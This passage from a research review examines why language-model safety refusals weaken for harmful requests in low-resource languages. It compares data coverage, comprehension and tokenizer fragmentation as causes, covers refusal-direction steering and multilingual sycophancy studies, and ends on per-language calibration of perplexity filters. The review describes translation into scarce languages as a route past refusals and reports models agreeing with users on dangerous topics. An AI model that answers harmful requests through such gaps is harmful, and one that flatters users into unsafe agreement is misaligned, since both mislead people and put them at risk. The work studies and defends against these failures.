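2. **Poor understanding:** the model misreads the request and misses the harm in it.
3. **Fragmentation:** the tokenizer cuts the request into pieces unlike those in the safety training, so the text looks unfamiliar and does not trigger a refusal.

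A language with little text online tends to have few safety examples, a model that reads it badly, and a tokenizer with few merges for it. Refusals would therefore fall as the token premium rises under any of the three explanations. The causes can also combine, since fragmentation may be one reason for poor understanding. Other comparisons can help to separate them:

| Comparison | If coverage is the cause | If understanding is the cause | If fragmentation is the cause |
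|---|---|---|---|
| Similarly scarce data, different scripts | Similar refusal rates | Similar refusal rates | More failures where the tokenizer cuts more finely |
| Same script and similar token premiums, different amounts of data | More failures with less data | More failures with less data | Similar refusal rates |
| Matched models, different tokenizers | Similar refusal rates | Different only if the tokenizer affects understanding | More failures with finer cuts |

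Assamese and Bengali share a script, but Assamese has far less text online, so the pair would suit the second comparison if their token premiums are close.

Comparing models that differ only in their tokenizers would give the clearest answer. Researchers could start with the 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with different tokenizers, give them all the same safety training, and then measure refusals in Turkish or Farsi. No published study appears to have done this. Earlier research showed that segmentation alone can affect safety behaviour in English. Ghosh and Jyothi measured sensitivity to segmentation in other languages, but on ordinary tasks rather than refusals.

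### Scarce languages in different scripts

The results of Aziz and colleagues allow a rough version of the first comparison. Their group of languages with the least data contains two in Latin script (Swahili and Yoruba) and four in other scripts (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala). On average, the three models refused 46% of harmful requests in the first two languages and 43% in the other four. Amharic, at 29%, accounts for the difference, since the other three non-Latin-script languages average 47%.

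The next table sets the drop in refusals beside the token premiums that Serval measured. (Serval used Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the successors of two of the tested models, so those premiums are approximate.)

| Language | Gemma: points below English | Gemma: token premium | Llama: points below English | Llama: token premium | Qwen: points below English | Qwen: token premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
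| Arabic | 4.4 | 1.52 | 13.0 | 1.73 | 7.0 | 1.66 |
| Hindi | 5.2 | 1.34 | 25.7 | 2.63 | 23.2 | 4.56 |
| Khmer | 23.6 | 2.43 | 47.9 | 8.50 | 58.4 | 6.27 |
| Swahili | 11.7 | – | 54.1 | – | 66.6 | – |

In Arabic, Hindi and Khmer, Gemma has both the lowest token premium and the smallest drop in refusals, as the fragmentation explanation predicts. But it also has by far the smallest drop in Swahili, where the tokenizers probably differ less, so it may have had better multilingual training. Refusals by Llama and Qwen drop more in Swahili than in Khmer, even though Swahili almost certainly needs far fewer tokens. That is hard to explain if fragmentation is the main cause.

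Translation errors and a limit on answer length may have distorted some of these figures. Google Translate produced the requests, and an automatic check found that its Khmer translations kept the least of the original meaning. Answers were cut off at 128 tokens, which at Llama's Khmer premium hold about as much as 15 English tokens. This could have raised or lowered the refusal rates. People checked 600 answers from the group with the least data and found 127 refusals, while the judge found 146. They read the same shortened answers, so their check can't show how the limit affected the rates.

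Zhang and colleagues' statistical model supports the same conclusion. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, it rates 44% of the requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili as harder to handle safely than their English versions, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Javanese and Swahili use Latin letters, while two of the other seven, Bengali and Thai, use three-byte characters.

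### Harm that a model detects but does not refuse

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it without refusing. To tell these apart, Aziz and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity. For each model, they averaged the activity $h$ at the last token of harmful requests and of harmless ones, using the ten languages with the most data. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, and each request gets a score:

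$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert} \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Removing this direction from the models' activity made them refuse far fewer harmful requests, so it affects refusal. It also separated harmful from harmless requests in the languages with the least data. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests had lower scores in these languages than in English, and fewer of them reached the range in which the models normally refuse.

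Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier from this internal activity and adjusted its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. During generation, the system strengthened the direction for requests classified as harmful and removed it for the rest. In the six languages with the least data, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

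The tokenizer stayed the same, so a model can refuse much more reliably without a new tokenizer. Fragmentation could still have lowered the scores in the first place. The repair also did not always work. For Amharic, Qwen's classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful requests, but the model still answered most of those.

Poor understanding may still contribute to these failures. On Global-MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%, the three models scored between 23.0% and 34.5% in the four of these languages it covers. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. A model can also detect harm from a few familiar words without understanding the whole request. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so some of the separation between them may reflect topic or style.

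Models don't always comply with requests in languages they understand poorly. In tests by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, refusals were more common in languages such as Odia, Punjabi and Gujarati. A small Mistral model refused 61.6% of all Punjabi requests, although a quarter of the requests in that language were designed to be harmless.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) supports the coverage explanation. It finds that data from languages with plenty of text contains useful safety knowledge, but that this knowledge does not transfer reliably to other languages without training examples in them. Adding such examples is therefore a promising remedy. The finding is weaker evidence that poor coverage causes the failures, because examples in a language could also help a model understand it better or cope with its fragmented tokens.

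### The case for fragmentation

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* makes the strongest claim that the tokenizer is responsible. It tests six open models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or propose something harmful. Each model was given a user's opinion and two prepared replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing. The reply with the higher average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice.

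Depending on the model, the models chose agreement 20.5% to 37.3% of the time in the languages with the most data, and 35.2% to 57.2% of the time in the five languages with the least, including Khmer and Burmese. Among the general-purpose models, agreement was more common in languages with more tokens per word.

Much of the rise is towards 50%, the result expected if a model cannot tell the replies apart, so poor understanding would produce a similar pattern. But poor understanding does not explain the whole rise, because several models agreed with users on dangerous topics more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

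The score also depends on the tokenizer because, as with the question about ribosomes, dividing by the number of tokens favours the reply that is cut more finely. If the tokenizer cuts the agreeing reply especially finely in Khmer but not in English, the model can look more sycophantic in Khmer even when the total surprisals are the same in both languages. Cutting both replies more finely by the same factor would not change the choice, so the size of the error depends on how unevenly the tokenizer cuts them.

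The study presents Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, as causal evidence. Its sycophancy rate was no higher in the middle group of languages, most of them Indian, than in the group with the most data (19.5% against 20.5%), but was 56.8% in the group with the least data. Sarvam-M's developers gave it both a suitable tokenizer and more training data for its target languages, so the result cannot show which of the two helped.

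In the study's regression, script and language family also explain much of the variation that remains after accounting for the amount of data. But 13 of the 38 languages are the only ones in their script. If each script has its own coefficient, the regression fits those 13 perfectly whatever their results. Even meaningless labels would then explain about half of the remaining variance, compared with the 42% to 67% calculated from the study's figures for script and language family.

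Fragmentation may therefore contribute to the gap, but nobody has isolated its effect on refusals outside English. The comparison between scripts suggests fragmentation is not the main cause in the languages tested so far. There is better evidence that training coverage causes the gap, though it doesn't rule out the model's poor understanding of the language as a cause.

### Perplexity filters

The tokenizer's effect is much clearer for perplexity filters, which block prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested one against attacks that contain computer-generated gibberish. The threshold was the highest loss per token among a set of harmful requests in plain English, and prompts below it passed. The filter caught nearly all the gibberish, but it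 also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions. A version that checked every run of ten tokens flagged 9%. A perplexity filter in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) flagged none of 3,000 test records containing fluent requests.

Because the filter uses loss per token, a single threshold has a different meaning in each language. Suppose a filter handles English and two other languages, A and B. Ordinary prompts in A and B have the same total surprisal, but the tokenizer cuts B five times as finely. Suppose also that the losses in each language follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean. (All the inputs are invented.)

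| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total surprisal of a prompt (bits) | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Tokens | 25 | 26 | 130 |
| Average bits per token | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary prompts flagged at a threshold of 5.0 | 5% | 50% | Almost none |
| Threshold that would flag 5% | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.25 |

With the English threshold, the filter would block ordinary prompts from half of A's speakers. In B it would rarely block anything, so it would offer little protection. An evaluator who looked only at the number of blocked prompts might conclude that people write more suspicious prompts in A, even though the only difference between A and B is the tokenizer.

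The remedy is to calibrate the filter separately for each language. A developer collects ordinary prompts in the language, computes their losses, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of the prompts, such as 5%, exceeds it. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applied the same principle, setting a threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate on harmless emails. It warned that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and might trigger the filter wrongly. A threshold that suits emails can therefore fail on other kinds of text in the same language.

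Calibration needs enough examples. With 200 ordinary prompts, only ten lie above a 5% threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The filter must also identify the language of each prompt, which is difficult for short or mixed-language text.

Switching to bits per byte would still require separate thresholds, because scripts differ in bytes per character. Changing the tokenizer also requires recalibration, because a tokenizer that produces more tokens lowers the loss per token and makes the old threshold too lenient.

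Even if a filter has the same false-alarm rate in every language, it may catch less gibberish in some, because ordinary text and gibberish may be harder to tell apart in those languages. So developers also need to measure how much gibberish the filter catches in each language.
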